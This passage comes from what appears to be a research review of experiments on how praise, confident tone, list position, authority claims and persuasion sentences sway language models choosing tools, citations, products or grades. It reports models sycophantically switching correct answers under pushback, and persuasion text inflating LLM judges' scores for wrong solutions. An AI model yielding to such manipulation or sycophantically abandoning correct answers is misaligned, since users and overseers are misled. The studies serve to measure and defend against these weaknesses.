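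Gupta and colleagues compared a model with itself before and after tuning, while Itzhak and colleagues examined why tuned models differ from each other. The results for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, show how both studies can be right. On logically valid arguments, tuning moved T5's bias score from −0.03 to 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1, and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. Tuning produced nearly all of the bias in both models, but in opposite directions. After the researchers swapped the instruction data, most versions of each model kept the original direction of their bias. It seems that the base model influences which biases appear and tuning influences how strong they become.

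None of this tests preference training, because the experiment swapped only instruction data.

Two studies from 2023 had already given mixed results. One of the two, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), compared GPT-3 with two later OpenAI models, one with instruction training and one that also had RLHF. One test measured the certainty effect, in which people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. The bias score was 0.00 for GPT-3, 0.24 for the instruction-trained model and 0.67 for the RLHF model. Another test measured belief bias, the tendency to accept an invalid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. There the scores were 0.04, 0.55 and 0.65, so most of the rise came before RLHF. OpenAI had not published exactly how the models differed, so something other than RLHF may explain part of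 the rises between the second and third models.

In the same study, the researchers offered two products, such as phones, with different prices and quality ratings, then added a decoy that was worse than one of them in both respects. A decoy shouldn't affect the choice between the other two. When the decoy was meant to make the cheaper product look good, the scores were −0.17, −0.08 and 0.08. The last score is a small effect in the direction seen in people. GPT-3's score was negative because it picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was.

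Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, found that tuning can make a model less sensitive to some changes to a question and more sensitive to others. They compared Llama 2 base models with the chat versions, which had been through both instruction training and RLHF. The base models changed their answers more when the researchers reworded survey questions in ways known to sway people, for example by replacing a neutral question with one that began "Wouldn't you agree". But the chat versions reacted more to typos and scrambled letters, which don't affect people's answers. Where such a change significantly affected both versions, the effect was larger for the chat version in 23 of 29 cases, and 81% larger on average.

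### Experiments on the preference stage itself

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that preference training can change how a model responds to pressure. Blank, Ying and colleagues asked OLMo-3-7B factual questions that it could answer, then challenged the right answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after instruction training and 32% of the time after direct preference optimization (DPO).

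The researchers then retrained the model on a part of the preference data in which a large Qwen model had written every chosen answer and a very small one every rejected answer. The retrained model switched 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels on the same texts, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, the retrained model switched only 0.6% of the time. Only the labels differed between the two runs, so they caused the difference. Instruction training on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the rise seen with DPO.

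Users corrected a fact in only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples in the data, and none of the chosen responses in those 11 gave up a right answer under pressure. But the large Qwen model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way when challenged. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on responses from different pairs of models, and the trained models switched answers more often when this ratio was larger. The new model had apparently learned a difference between the two models that supplied its training responses, even though no single example showed it.

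Not all preference training has this effect. In the official checkpoints of Tülu 3, whose data draws on a wide pool of models, switching fell slightly at the preference stage. When the researchers replaced that data with answers from the two Qwen models, switching more than doubled.

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, comes closest to testing commercial choices. In 26 of 42 categories, the brand that 102 models named most often differed from the one they recommended most often. For example, when asked to name a running shoe brand, they tended to say Nike, but they recommended Brooks. To find out where in training this preference arises, Parikh gave checkpoints of three open models the same short lists of brands, in both orders, and measured the probability of each pick.

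Instruction training changed the recommended brand's share against the more famous one by 4 to 6 points, raising it in one model and lowering it in the other two. DPO then raised it in all three, by 24 points in OLMo 3 7B, 11 in Tülu 3 8B and 16 in OLMo 3.1 32B. The preference data again had almost no direct examples. In 260,000 pairs from OLMo 3, Parikh found three chosen answers and one rejected answer that recommended one of these brands first.

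The judge that labeled the data may be a source of the preference. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tülu 3's preference data, and DPO moved Tülu's picks 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). A similar test on the OLMo models, which had no single judge, found no clear effect.

The 24-point result for OLMo 3 7B is less certain than it appears. When Parikh had the model write out its picks from longer lists, the recommended brand's share rose only from 34% to 36% at the DPO stage, and reached 42% only after a final stage of reinforcement learning. All three models also come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe. The experiment shows that preference training can change which product a model picks. Because the lists contained only brand names, it doesn't show that preference training makes a model favor a product with a more confident description.

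### An experiment that would decide it

No published study seems to have measured how the effect of a wording cue changes across the stages of training, or to have scored product descriptions with a reward model and compared the scores with a language model's choices. Researchers could do both with existing open models.

Researchers could write pairs of product descriptions that differ in only one feature, such as confident tone, and show each pair in both orders to the base, instruction-trained and preference-trained checkpoints of one model. Because the base model is weak at following instructions, they would measure the probability of each product's name as the continuation of a sentence like "Of these two, I'd buy". If a confident tone multiplied a product's odds by 1.5 in all three checkpoints, pretraining would be the likely source of the bias. If the effect jumped after instruction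 training or after preference training, that would suggest that stage caused the increase.

The descriptions would also need some useful differences, such as a lower price or a longer warranty. If preference training doubled the effects of both a confident tone and a lower price, the model would have become more responsive to descriptions in general. If training specifically strengthened the model's preference for a confident tone, the effect of tone would increase more than the effect of price.

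Researchers can't tell from a jump at one stage what in the data caused it. To find out, they could copy the method of Blank and colleagues and train copies of the same instruction-trained model on the original preference labels, on swapped labels, and on data in which chosen and rejected answers are equally confident. If the preference for confident descriptions appeared with the original labels, reversed with the swapped ones and disappeared with the balanced data, preference training would be the cause. They would need to train each version with several random seeds, because the cognitive biases that Itzhak and colleagues measured sometimes changed substantially between seeds.

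Finally, a reward model could score each description as an answer to a request to describe the product. If a biased reward model explains the choices, the features that raise these scores most should also raise the preference-trained model's pick rates most. The base model's picks would also have to follow the scores less closely. Otherwise, the match might only reflect what the reward model and the preference-trained model both learned from similar web text.

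## Praise, confident tone and layout

Praise that says nothing checkable, such as calling a product "world-class", changes what models choose, but the size of the effect varies greatly by setting. Praise has a large effect in short tool descriptions, while a promotional tone gives no advantage when a model picks a source to cite. None of these experiments tests whether preference training is the cause.

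### Praise in tool descriptions

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a user's request and the descriptions of two tools, and had them call one. For a weather forecast, both descriptions used the same words to state what the tool needs and what it returns, but one could also open with praise. The four kinds of praise were superlatives ("world-class"), social proof (the tool is popular with developers), authority (well-known software architects vouch for it) and outcome framing (it promises a good result, such as delighted users). "Stacked" praise used one short phrase of each kind. A script checked that the phrases contained no numbers, units or words about what the tool can do, and neutral filler evened out the lengths.

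Wang ran every pair in both orders. Wang also preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data, and kept three of the 14 subject areas sealed until the analysis of the others was final.

Stacked praise raised nano's pick rate by 44 points, to 96%, and mini's by 43 points, to 90%. The odds rose by a factor of about 23 for nano and 10 for mini.

| Added to the description | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
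|---|---|---|
| Superlative | +31 | +39 |
| Social proof | +18 | +16 |
| Authority | +7 | +24 |
| Outcome framing | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| Verifiable specification | +28 | +40 |

*Change in pick rate in percentage points, from Wang. The effects of outcome framing on both models, and of authority on nano, are too small to distinguish reliably from zero.*

One superlative did about as well as a verifiable specification, which for the weather tool was a 9 km forecast grid and an update every six hours. The specification had little bearing on the task, because the user hadn't asked for a fine grid and the rival tool listed no figure to compare. The result therefore doesn't show that the models can't tell a fact from a boast. Still, a careful buyer would give the specification more weight than "world-class", because a seller who lies about a number risks getting caught.

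Wang calls the results provisional because two raters have not yet checked whether any of the phrases counts as a verifiable claim. The preregistered plan was also kept in Wang's own repository rather than an outside registry, and mini was tested on only three of the 11 open subject areas. In the sealed areas, stacked praise added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect in those areas, but the sealed test was small and could reliably detect only effects of at least 16 to 26 points.

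### Praise for the wrong tool

In those trials either tool could do the job, but Wang also tested praise for tools that couldn't. In one case the user wants a forecast for Nairobi, but the praised tool covers only the United States. Neither model picked a tool with the wrong coverage, whether or not it was praised.

The result was different when a numeric limit made the praised tool unusable. In one case, the user wants to send a newsletter to 120 subscribers in a single message, and the praised tool allows three recipients while its rival allows 500. Across four such cases, stacked praise raised nano's picks of the unusable tool from 16% to 51%. Mini ran on two of these cases, and its picks rose from 0% to 21%.

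The effect of praise varied widely around this average. For the newsletter, nano's wrong picks rose from 0% to 20%. For a web search that needed 15 sources, where the praised tool returned five results and its rival 20, they rose from 8% to 68%. For a 300 MB file, with limits of 5 MB and 2 GB, they rose from 50% to 80%. In this last case nano was guessing even without praise, presumably because it had to convert units. Praise seems to do the most damage when the facts are hard for the model to compare, although a handful of cases can't establish that. Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing the data, and in these trials the praise also made the description longer. Moving the limits out of the prose into separate fields reduced the errors.

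Praise added at most 3 points to how often models picked a tool that required needless access to the user's contacts and location. But the right choice was easy in that test, because the request included a statement that the task needed no personal data.

### The pull of list position

When the two descriptions were identical, both models picked the first tool about 72 points more often than the second, or roughly 86% of the time against 14%. That is a larger gap than stacked praise produced. Averages over both orders also hide where praise does its work:

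| Pick rate of the tool | Nano, no praise | Nano, stacked praise | Mini, no praise | Mini, stacked praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed first | 76% | 94% | 86% | 98% |
| Listed second | 29% | 98% | 8% | 82% |

*From Wang's analysis of praise by position.*

A tool in first place already won most of the time, so praise could add little. For a tool in second place, praise raised mini's pick rate by 74 points. A praised tool in second place did better with nano than a plain tool in first place, and about equally well with mini.

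Order had no effect when coverage decided the choice, which suggests that position works mainly as a tie-breaker. However, when nano had to compare numeric limits and the weaker tool was praised, it chose the capable tool about 85% of the time if that tool came second and only about 14% of the time if it came first. This strong preference for the second tool doesn't fit the tie-breaker explanation, and its cause is unclear.

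An earlier, exploratory experiment by Wang tested five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It paired a neutral tool description with a sales-heavy one that was also longer and contained capability words such as "fastest". Wang chose subject areas where earlier runs had shown large effects, so the results are a guide to the effect's direction but not its size. All five models favored the sales-heavy description, choosing it in about 68% of trials for Claude and up to about 95% for DeepSeek. When both descriptions were neutral, DeepSeek and the OpenAI models picked the first in 80% to 97% of trials, but Claude picked the second in 79%. Moving a tool to the top of the list can therefore make some models more likely to choose it and others less likely.

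In another exploratory test, adding invented statistics and endorsements to plain puffery lowered the overall pick rate by 2 points. Most of the models already chose the praised tool nearly every time, so there was little room for the false details to raise the rate.

### What wins a citation

Tool descriptions are a few sentences long, but answer engines read whole pages when choosing a source, and the results look different. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) replaced the brand and publisher names in 100 product reviews with invented ones. GPT-4o then wrote pairs of versions that differed in one of 18 factors, such as whether the review gives a price. Each of six models received a question and the two versions, presented as the only web search results, and wrote an answer with links. The researchers recorded which version it cited first.

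For most factors there were 80 pairs, three wordings of the question, two orders and five repeats, which makes 2,400 trials per model. Over all factors and models, the total was 252,000. The researchers fitted this formula separately to each factor and model:

log-odds(A cited first) = β₀ + β₁X + u + v

A is the version they expected to win. X is +0.5 if A comes first and −0.5 if it comes second, so β₁ captures position bias. The terms u and v let the result vary between pairs of reviews and between orders of the same pair. The odds ratio after these adjustments is e^β₀. It describes a typical pair, so the average over all pairs is usually less extreme.

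| Comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident over hedged | 599 | 754 | 10.6 | 2.67* | 5.44 | 4.75 |
| Neutral over promotional | 1.45* | 362* | 2.02 | 1.31 | 1.81 | 2.08* |
| Structured over dense | 1.68 | 1.03* | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.25 |
| First over second position | >10,000* | >10,000 | >10,000 | 2,002 | 1,795 | >10,000 |

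*Odds ratios from Vishwakarma and colleagues. An asterisk marks a fit that produced a convergence warning. The text of the paper names the fourth model as GPT-5-Nano.*

An odds ratio of 2.67 means that, in a typical pair, the confident version came first about 73% of the time, and a ratio of 10.6 means about 91%. Ratios in the hundreds or thousands are imprecise because the estimate can grow without limit when one version wins almost every time, so 599 and 754 both mean "nearly always".

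The researchers work for Sprinklr, a marketing-software company, and turned the results into a checklist that the company tried out internally. They overstate some results, writing that four factors had odds ratios above 100 in all six models: being on topic, giving a price, having a recent date instead of an old one, and coming first. In their table, only topic and position have ratios above 100 in every model. The ratio for price is between 6 and 37 in four models, and the ratio for a recent date is 68.7 in one model and 14.4 in another. A price and a recent date still help in every model, but they are facts about the page, not matters of tone.

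### Is it confidence or the lack of doubt?

All six models cited the confident version first more often than the hedged one. But the hedging was extreme. One hedged review says a robot vacuum "might possibly deliver cleaning with what could be around 30,000 Pa suction". The confident version states the figure outright and calls the cleaning "exceptional". A reader has good reason to prefer a source that seems to know the figure, so part of the effect isn't a bias. The confident version also adds a little praise, so the two versions differ in more than confidence.

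*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes a Llama model that gave the lowest marks to job interview answers such as "I try to be constructive", and attributes this to the tentative phrasing. But the answers were also short and general, and in at least one case the model's output listed a lack of detail as the reason.

Scientific papers provide a better test, because one experiment compared originals with bolder and more cautious versions. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Two language models rewrote each paper in six ways, each in two opposite directions. Five other language-model set-ups then reviewed these versions under a standard prompt and a strict one.

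More assertive claims of novelty raised the overall score by 0.19 points on average, and more cautious claims lowered it by 0.35, so the penalty for caution made up about two-thirds of the gap between bold and cautious papers. Fein and colleagues similarly found that reward models gave lower scores to correct answers that expressed doubt, though this doesn't show that the two effects have a common cause. Emphasizing the paper's comparisons with other methods raised the score by 0.29 points, and playing them down lowered it by 0.30. Fancier or simpler vocabulary changed the score by less than 0.02 in either direction.

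Averaged over all six features, the rewrites in the less favorable direction lowered papers' scores by about 0.3 points or more when Claude Sonnet 5 was the reviewer, but had almost no effect when GPT-5.5 was. Li and colleagues told the rewriting models to preserve the methods, values and findings, but let them revise tables and the interpretation of results, so the rewrites changed more than the wording. Emphasizing a comparison can help a reviewer notice a real strength, so the effect of framing the evidence is harder to call a bias than an effect of vocabulary would have been.

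### Layout

In the citation experiment, a structured page with sections had no consistent advantage over dense paragraphs. Three models slightly favoured the structured version and three the dense one. By contrast, the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the answer with a list in about nine pairs out of ten. If language models applied a reward model's preferences to whatever they read, layout should have been one of the strongest cues. At least for citations, the result is evidence against that simple account of how a bias could carry over from writing to choosing.

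Other research has found more support for structure. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) derived writing rules from the preferences of generative search engines, and the rules repeatedly recommend headings and lists. The engines may prefer these partly because pages with clear headings are often well organized in other ways too.

Layout could also affect whether a page reaches the model at all. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, describes an experiment in which structural fields helped a search system retrieve a page without necessarily helping the page at later stages. Vishwakarma and colleagues gave both pages directly to the model, so their test would miss any such benefit.

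The effect of layout is also hard to isolate. *CITECHOICE* (2026) had a model write a prose version and a structured version of each page from the same facts, and checked that both kept the claims, figures and caveats. But only 36% of the structured sentences appeared word for word in the prose, so a difference in results between the two versions could come from the wording as well as the headings.

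### Why praise helps a tool more than a source

Praise multiplied the odds that a tool was selected by 10 to 23, but answer engines slightly favored neutral reviews over promotional ones. The odds ratio in favor of neutral reviews was between 1.3 and 2.1 for five of the six models. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an odds ratio of 362, but that came from a fit with a convergence warning. By the researchers' count, the preference was statistically significant in at most three models. So a promotional tone did not help a review and may have hurt it slightly.

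The most likely explanation is that the models were choosing different things. In a tool registry, the praise describes the option itself, so a model that gives any weight to "world-class" has a reason to call that tool. In the citation test, the praise describes a vacuum cleaner, but the model is choosing between two reviews of it that contain the same facts. Enthusiasm doesn't make either review a better source, and may even suggest that the writer has something to sell. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* includes a similar rule, which is to keep the page informational and avoid promotional or persuasive content.

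The amount of praise also differed. Wang added one to four short phrases to a plain description, while Vishwakarma and colleagues tested a tone they describe as excessively enthusiastic. Milder praise might not hurt a review, since the confident version of their vacuum review mentioned "exceptional" cleaning and confident versions still won.

One possible reason praise matters more for tools than for reviews is that a few phrases make up a much larger share of a short tool description than of a full review. The model's having no other basis for choosing between tools can't fully explain the difference, since the paired reviews were also designed to match in everything except tone.

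The two studies used different models and different products, so they are only loosely comparable. A direct test would show a model the same two product pages, one plain and one full of praise, and ask in some trials which product to buy and in others which page to cite. If the explanation is right, praise would help a page when the model chooses a product but not when it chooses a citation.

### Persuading a judge of a wrong answer

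Mathematics allows a cleaner test of empty wording because wording can't make a wrong solution right. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected questions from six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. They then added a sentence meant to persuade and asked 14 LLM judges to score each solution from 0 to 5.

The sentences used seven techniques: flattery, pity, expert approval, majority agreement, "consistency", "reciprocity" and "identity". Consistency meant claiming that the method matched reasoning the judge had supported before. Reciprocity meant asking the judge to recognize the writer's effort, and identity meant appealing to its role as a model that values logic.

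Hwang and colleagues report detailed results for four judges on six benchmarks, which gives 24 combinations per technique. Reciprocity raised the score in 23 of them and consistency in 22, but pity raised it in only seven. The largest rise was 8%, when consistency moved GPT-3.5's average score on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19.

The paper's average effects are slightly inflated because they include only the combinations where the score rose. The difference is small for consistency, where the average rise is 3.6% by that method and about 3.2% over all 24 combinations, or roughly a tenth of a point. For the claim that most people agree with the solution, the paper reports an average rise of 1.4%, but over all 24 combinations the score fell by about 0.7%, mainly because GPT-4o gave such solutions lower scores on every benchmark.

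Each of the 14 judges inflated some scores, and Hwang and colleagues conclude that all of them are vulnerable to persuasion. But GPT-4o lowered its score in 28 of 42 combinations of persuasion technique and benchmark.

With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, combining the consistency and identity techniques raised scores by 6% to 11%, compared with 2% to 3% for consistency alone. The same judge compared pairs of solutions to 100 questions. Adding the consistency sentence to one solution in each pair raised its win rate from 36% to 42%. The other solution's win rate fell only from 41% to 40.5%, so most of the gain came from former ties. As with list position, the extra wording seems to matter most when the judge has no clear preference.

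### Reasons matter more than rhetoric

A supporting explanation can make a judge model less likely to reject a wrong answer, but more persuasive language doesn't necessarily increase the effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to decide whether an answer to a question about an image was right. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers. A plain explanation supporting the answer lowered this rate by 12.7 points, and a step-by-step rationale lowered it by 13.8. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques lowered it by 12.5 points on average.

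Three language models also rated how much persuasive rhetoric each argument contained. Across the 41 techniques, the correlation between this rating and the drop in the judges' rejection of wrong answers was 0.00. Threats, the technique rated highest, lowered rejection by 15.2 points. The technique rated lowest, which packed in information, lowered it by 14.4, so ordinary reasons were enough to mislead the judges. Much stronger rhetoric might still have an effect, because the average ratings covered only about one point of a five-point scale.

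Filler that looked like an explanation but contained nothing about the question made the judges slightly more likely to reject an answer. An explanation taken from a different question made all 14 judges more likely to reject the answer. The judges were therefore responding to support for the particular answer, not just to extra text.

Plausible explanations also made the judges accept more right answers. To separate a change in standards from a change in ability, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

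d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, and R is the share of right answers it rejects. The function z converts a share to a position on the normal bell curve, with 50% at zero. A high d′ means that the judge separates right from wrong well, and a low c means that it accepts answers readily. With a plain explanation, the judges became more lenient but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average W fell from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the average R fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. In the formulas, these averages lower c from about −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ moves only from 0.54 to 0.61.

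Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation, so the average effect of a plausible reason doesn't hold for every judge.

In law, reasons and rhetoric are harder to separate, because a good argument is supposed to persuade. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, chose 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 set-ups of these and other models acted as judge. The stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. Sides were assigned at random, so every advocate would have won half the time if the judges had ignored the quality of advocacy.

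To test whether weak advocates lost because of their arguments or their writing, the researchers gave advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If weak advocates lost because they missed good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap between them and stronger advocates. The gap shrank for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. In eight match-ups between an advocate with the summary and the same model without it, the one with the summary won 51% to 68% of the time, but only one of the eight results was significant on its own.

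Legal content therefore matters, though apparently only a little. Rhetoric may not explain the rest. A strong advocate may find the best arguments without help, and two advocates making the same points can still differ in logic, order and emphasis. Those are differences of form, but a good judge might care about some of them.

Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest. The models seem to respond to something that the graduates didn't see or didn't value. But the graduates are an uncertain standard, since they disagreed with each other on 80 of the 180 pairs.

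## Claims of authority and popularity, and what they are worth

Some models will recommend an expert-endorsed or best-selling product even when it costs 10% to 20% more than an otherwise identical one. Warnings that stock is running low usually have much less effect. The most likely reason is that expert approval and high sales, if real, are evidence of quality, while low stock is weak evidence of it. But models also respond to some wordings that carry no information. The same claim can have ten times as much effect on one model as on another.

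### An unknown brand against a famous one

In the skincare tests described earlier, the models chose a real brand over nine invented ones in every trial when all ten had the same specifications. When Chu and Hou instead paired a real brand with an invented one that had clearly better specifications, the models chose the real brand in only about 3% of trials.

Next, Chu and Hou gave the invented brand an advantage in one respect at a time, in five steps from none to large. With no advantage in rating, the brand won 6% of trials. The smallest advantage raised this to 64%, and larger ones raised it only to about 75%. Chu and Hou drew a straight line between the first two points and estimated that the brand would win half the time with a lead of 0.075 stars. By the same method, they estimated that it would also win half the time with a discount of 7.3% or with 1.6 times as many reviews.

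Models differed widely around this average. When one option had the smallest rating advantage, GPT-4o-mini chose it in 92% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash in 83%, and Claude Sonnet in 22%. Claude Sonnet's rate leveled off at 42.5% with the larger advantages that Chu and Hou tested.

Switching brands over a tenth of a star is defensible, because the standard description listed 5,000 reviews for each product. If individual ratings vary by about one star, chance would rarely produce a gap of 0.1 between two averages based on that many reviews. The gap is therefore probably real, though a buyer might not care about a difference that small.

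The pattern also held for products that are easier to compare. Anker cables and Duracell batteries won every valid trial against invented brands with the same specifications. Invented brands with the smallest rating advantage beat Duracell 67% of the time and Anker 43%.

### Evidence and sales pressure

If a small real advantage can beat a famous name, a sentence that only suggests an advantage might too. In their second experiment, Chu and Hou kept the two products' specifications identical and added marketing copy to the invented brand's description, while the real brand's description stayed neutral.

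The authority copy said that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial of 120 people had shown it worked. The social proof copy mentioned thousands of positive reviews and said that 92% of users reported an improvement. The other three kinds relied on sales pressure. The anchoring copy compared the price with that of more expensive products, the scarcity copy said that small batches often sell out within days, and the loss aversion copy warned of skin damage without the product.

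| Model | Authority | Social proof | Anchoring | Scarcity | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 55% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 69% | 34% | 32% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 81% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| All three | 73.3% | 50.7% | 12.9% | 11.6% | 9.6% |

*Share of trials in which the invented brand won, with copy of moderate intensity, from Chu and Hou. Without any copy it won about 4%.*

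The gap between authority and the three kinds of sales pressure is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between authority and social proof is less certain, because their 95% intervals overlap (59% to 87% for authority, 34% to 68% for social proof).

These cues differ in more than the type of persuasion. A claim that 92% of users improved is about whether the product works, so the social proof result doesn't measure the effect of popularity alone. The anchoring copy also promised "clinical-level results" but cited no study and gave no success rate, and it had little effect. The more effective cues may have worked because they appeared to report a measurement.

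Chu and Hou also tested a subtle and an extreme version of the authority copy. The subtle version said only that dermatologists had given input, and won 12% to 15% of trials, depending on the model. The extreme version named a Stanford laboratory, a journal and an award, and said 97% of dermatologists recommended the product. It won 92.5% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 100% with Gemini, but only 8.8% with Claude, compared with 55% for the moderate version.

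Claude's rate also fell, to 21%, when moderate social proof accompanied the moderate authority claim, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 91%. Chu and Hou compare Claude to a reader who finds a claim too good to be true. That is plausible, but the extreme version also named institutions that Claude may know something about and left out the number of participants. With only three versions, the experiment can't separate these explanations. Claude's 55% is also imprecise, with an interval from 24% to 85%.

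Claude also resisted real advantages in rating, so its resistance to invented claims may come partly from a stronger preference for the known brand. That resistance therefore doesn't prove that Claude is good at spotting invented claims.

### Converting the effect into stars

Chu and Hou measured the effect of authority copy by finding the rating advantage that would win equally often. In the first experiment, the invented brand won 64.3% of trials with the smallest rating advantage and 76.7% with the next, which the published figures imply were 0.1 and 0.2 stars. With authority copy it won 73.3%, nearly three-quarters of the way between those two results, so the copy was equivalent to 0.17 stars. By the same method, it was equivalent to a 15.3% discount or 1.92 times as many reviews. Social proof was equivalent to 0.08 stars, and each of the three kinds of sales pressure to about 0.01.

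The value of 0.17 stars is less precise than it looks, because the win rate hardly rises after the first step. The lower end of the interval for authority, 58.9%, corresponds to about 0.09 stars. The upper end, 86.7%, has no equivalent in stars, because even the largest rating advantage in the experiment won only about 75% of trials. The conversion fails for Claude alone, because the authority copy won more often than any lead in rating did.

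The conversion also combines results from two separate experiments. No model had to choose between a product with a better rating and one with a clinical claim.

### Raising the price until the claim stops working

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, put the claim and its cost into the same choice. They wrote descriptions of two products with the same price, rating and features, and added one sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The premium at that point is the claim's price-equivalent:

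PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2

Here g is the premium as a percentage of the other product's price, and S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the claim.

The researchers tested premiums of 0%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26%. When the share crossed 50% between two premiums, they drew a straight line between the two points to estimate where it crossed. For example, if a model chose the product 60% of the time at a premium of 12% and 45% of the time at 18%, the price-equivalent would be 16%.

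The experiment used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, with 24 trials for each combination of pair and premium. The claim appeared equally often on each product in a pair, and each arrangement appeared in both orders, so position bias can't favor the product with the claim. The result can still be misleading, because a model that always picks the first product will pick the one with the claim 50% of the time, the same as a model unaffected by the claim. Llama-3.1-8B picked the first product in about 97% of trials, so the researchers left it out of their comparisons between models.

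Sometimes the share never crosses 50% in the range tested, so the result is only a bound, which statisticians call a censored value. If a model still picks the product more than half the time at a 26% premium, its price-equivalent is above 26%. If it picks the product less than half the time at equal prices, its price-equivalent is zero or less.

### What each claim is worth to GPT-4o

The fullest results are for GPT-4o, an older model that served as the reference.

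| Sentence added to the product | Pick rate at equal price | Price-equivalent, headphones | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by experts in the right field | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
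| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (rival: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% | above 26% |
| A serial number is printed on the housing | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

*From Buecheler and colleagues. The pick rates are for headphones.*

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the best seller with 10,000 customers in all 144 trials. It still chose that product more often than not at premiums of up to 12.9%, or about $17 on $130 headphones.

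Pick rates alone don't show how much a sentence is worth. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with a printed serial number 99% of the time, almost as often as the pair described as a best seller. When two products are otherwise identical, a trivial detail is enough to break the tie. But a 2% higher price cancelled the serial number's effect. Six of the sentences tested won at least 95% of trials at equal prices, yet their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

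This happens because a pick rate can't exceed 100%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a bonus of 5 gives a pick rate of 99.3% and a bonus of 10 gives 99.995%. An experiment with 144 trials is too small to distinguish the two, although one bonus is twice the other. The same limit applies to Wang's tests of praised tools, in which the pick rates reached 90% and 96%.

A claim with a higher pick rate can be worth less. The sentence about low stock won 95% of trials and the sentence about buyers who keep the product won 72%, but the second was worth about 14 times as much. Although GPT-4o preferred it less consistently, the preference weakened only slowly as the price rose.

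GPT-4o also responded to the kind of expert named, not just to the word "experts". "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine, where "coffee experts" was worth 21.6%.

The jump between 1,000 and 10,000 customers has at least two possible explanations. The larger claim also adds the word "best-selling", which may be responsible instead of the number. Or the smaller claim may have given the model no new information, since each product in the researchers' printed example already has 4,400 ratings, which suggests that more than 1,000 people chose it.

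A further test weakly supports the first explanation. For each of five headphone pairs, the researchers compared nine sentences, three each about popularity, expert approval and low stock. The strongest popularity claim again mentioned 10,000 customers, but called the product "super popular" instead of best-selling. A claim about expert approval did best for all five pairs.

To check that length wasn't responsible, Buecheler and colleagues compared the best-seller claim with an equally long neutral sentence. The claim was still worth 10.6%. They also tested claims about popularity, expert approval and scarcity in pairs and all together. The effects seemed additive, with no sign of the drop that Chu and Hou saw in Claude. However, this test used only GPT-4o and could have missed a moderate interaction.

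All these percentages are rough, and the broad order of the claims is more reliable than any single figure. The value of the best-seller claim ranged from 10.0% on one headphone pair to more than 26% on another. It also ranged from 10.2% to 17.7% when the researchers reworded the request to the model. In a separate test on one pair, twelve truthful rewrites of the same description gave price-equivalents from 2.3% to 8.0%.

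### Why the price depends on the model

A price-equivalent depends on how much a model cares about price, as well as on how much it likes the claim. If the log-odds of choosing the product fall steadily as its price rises, the relation is simple:

log-odds = δ − λg, so PE = δ / λ

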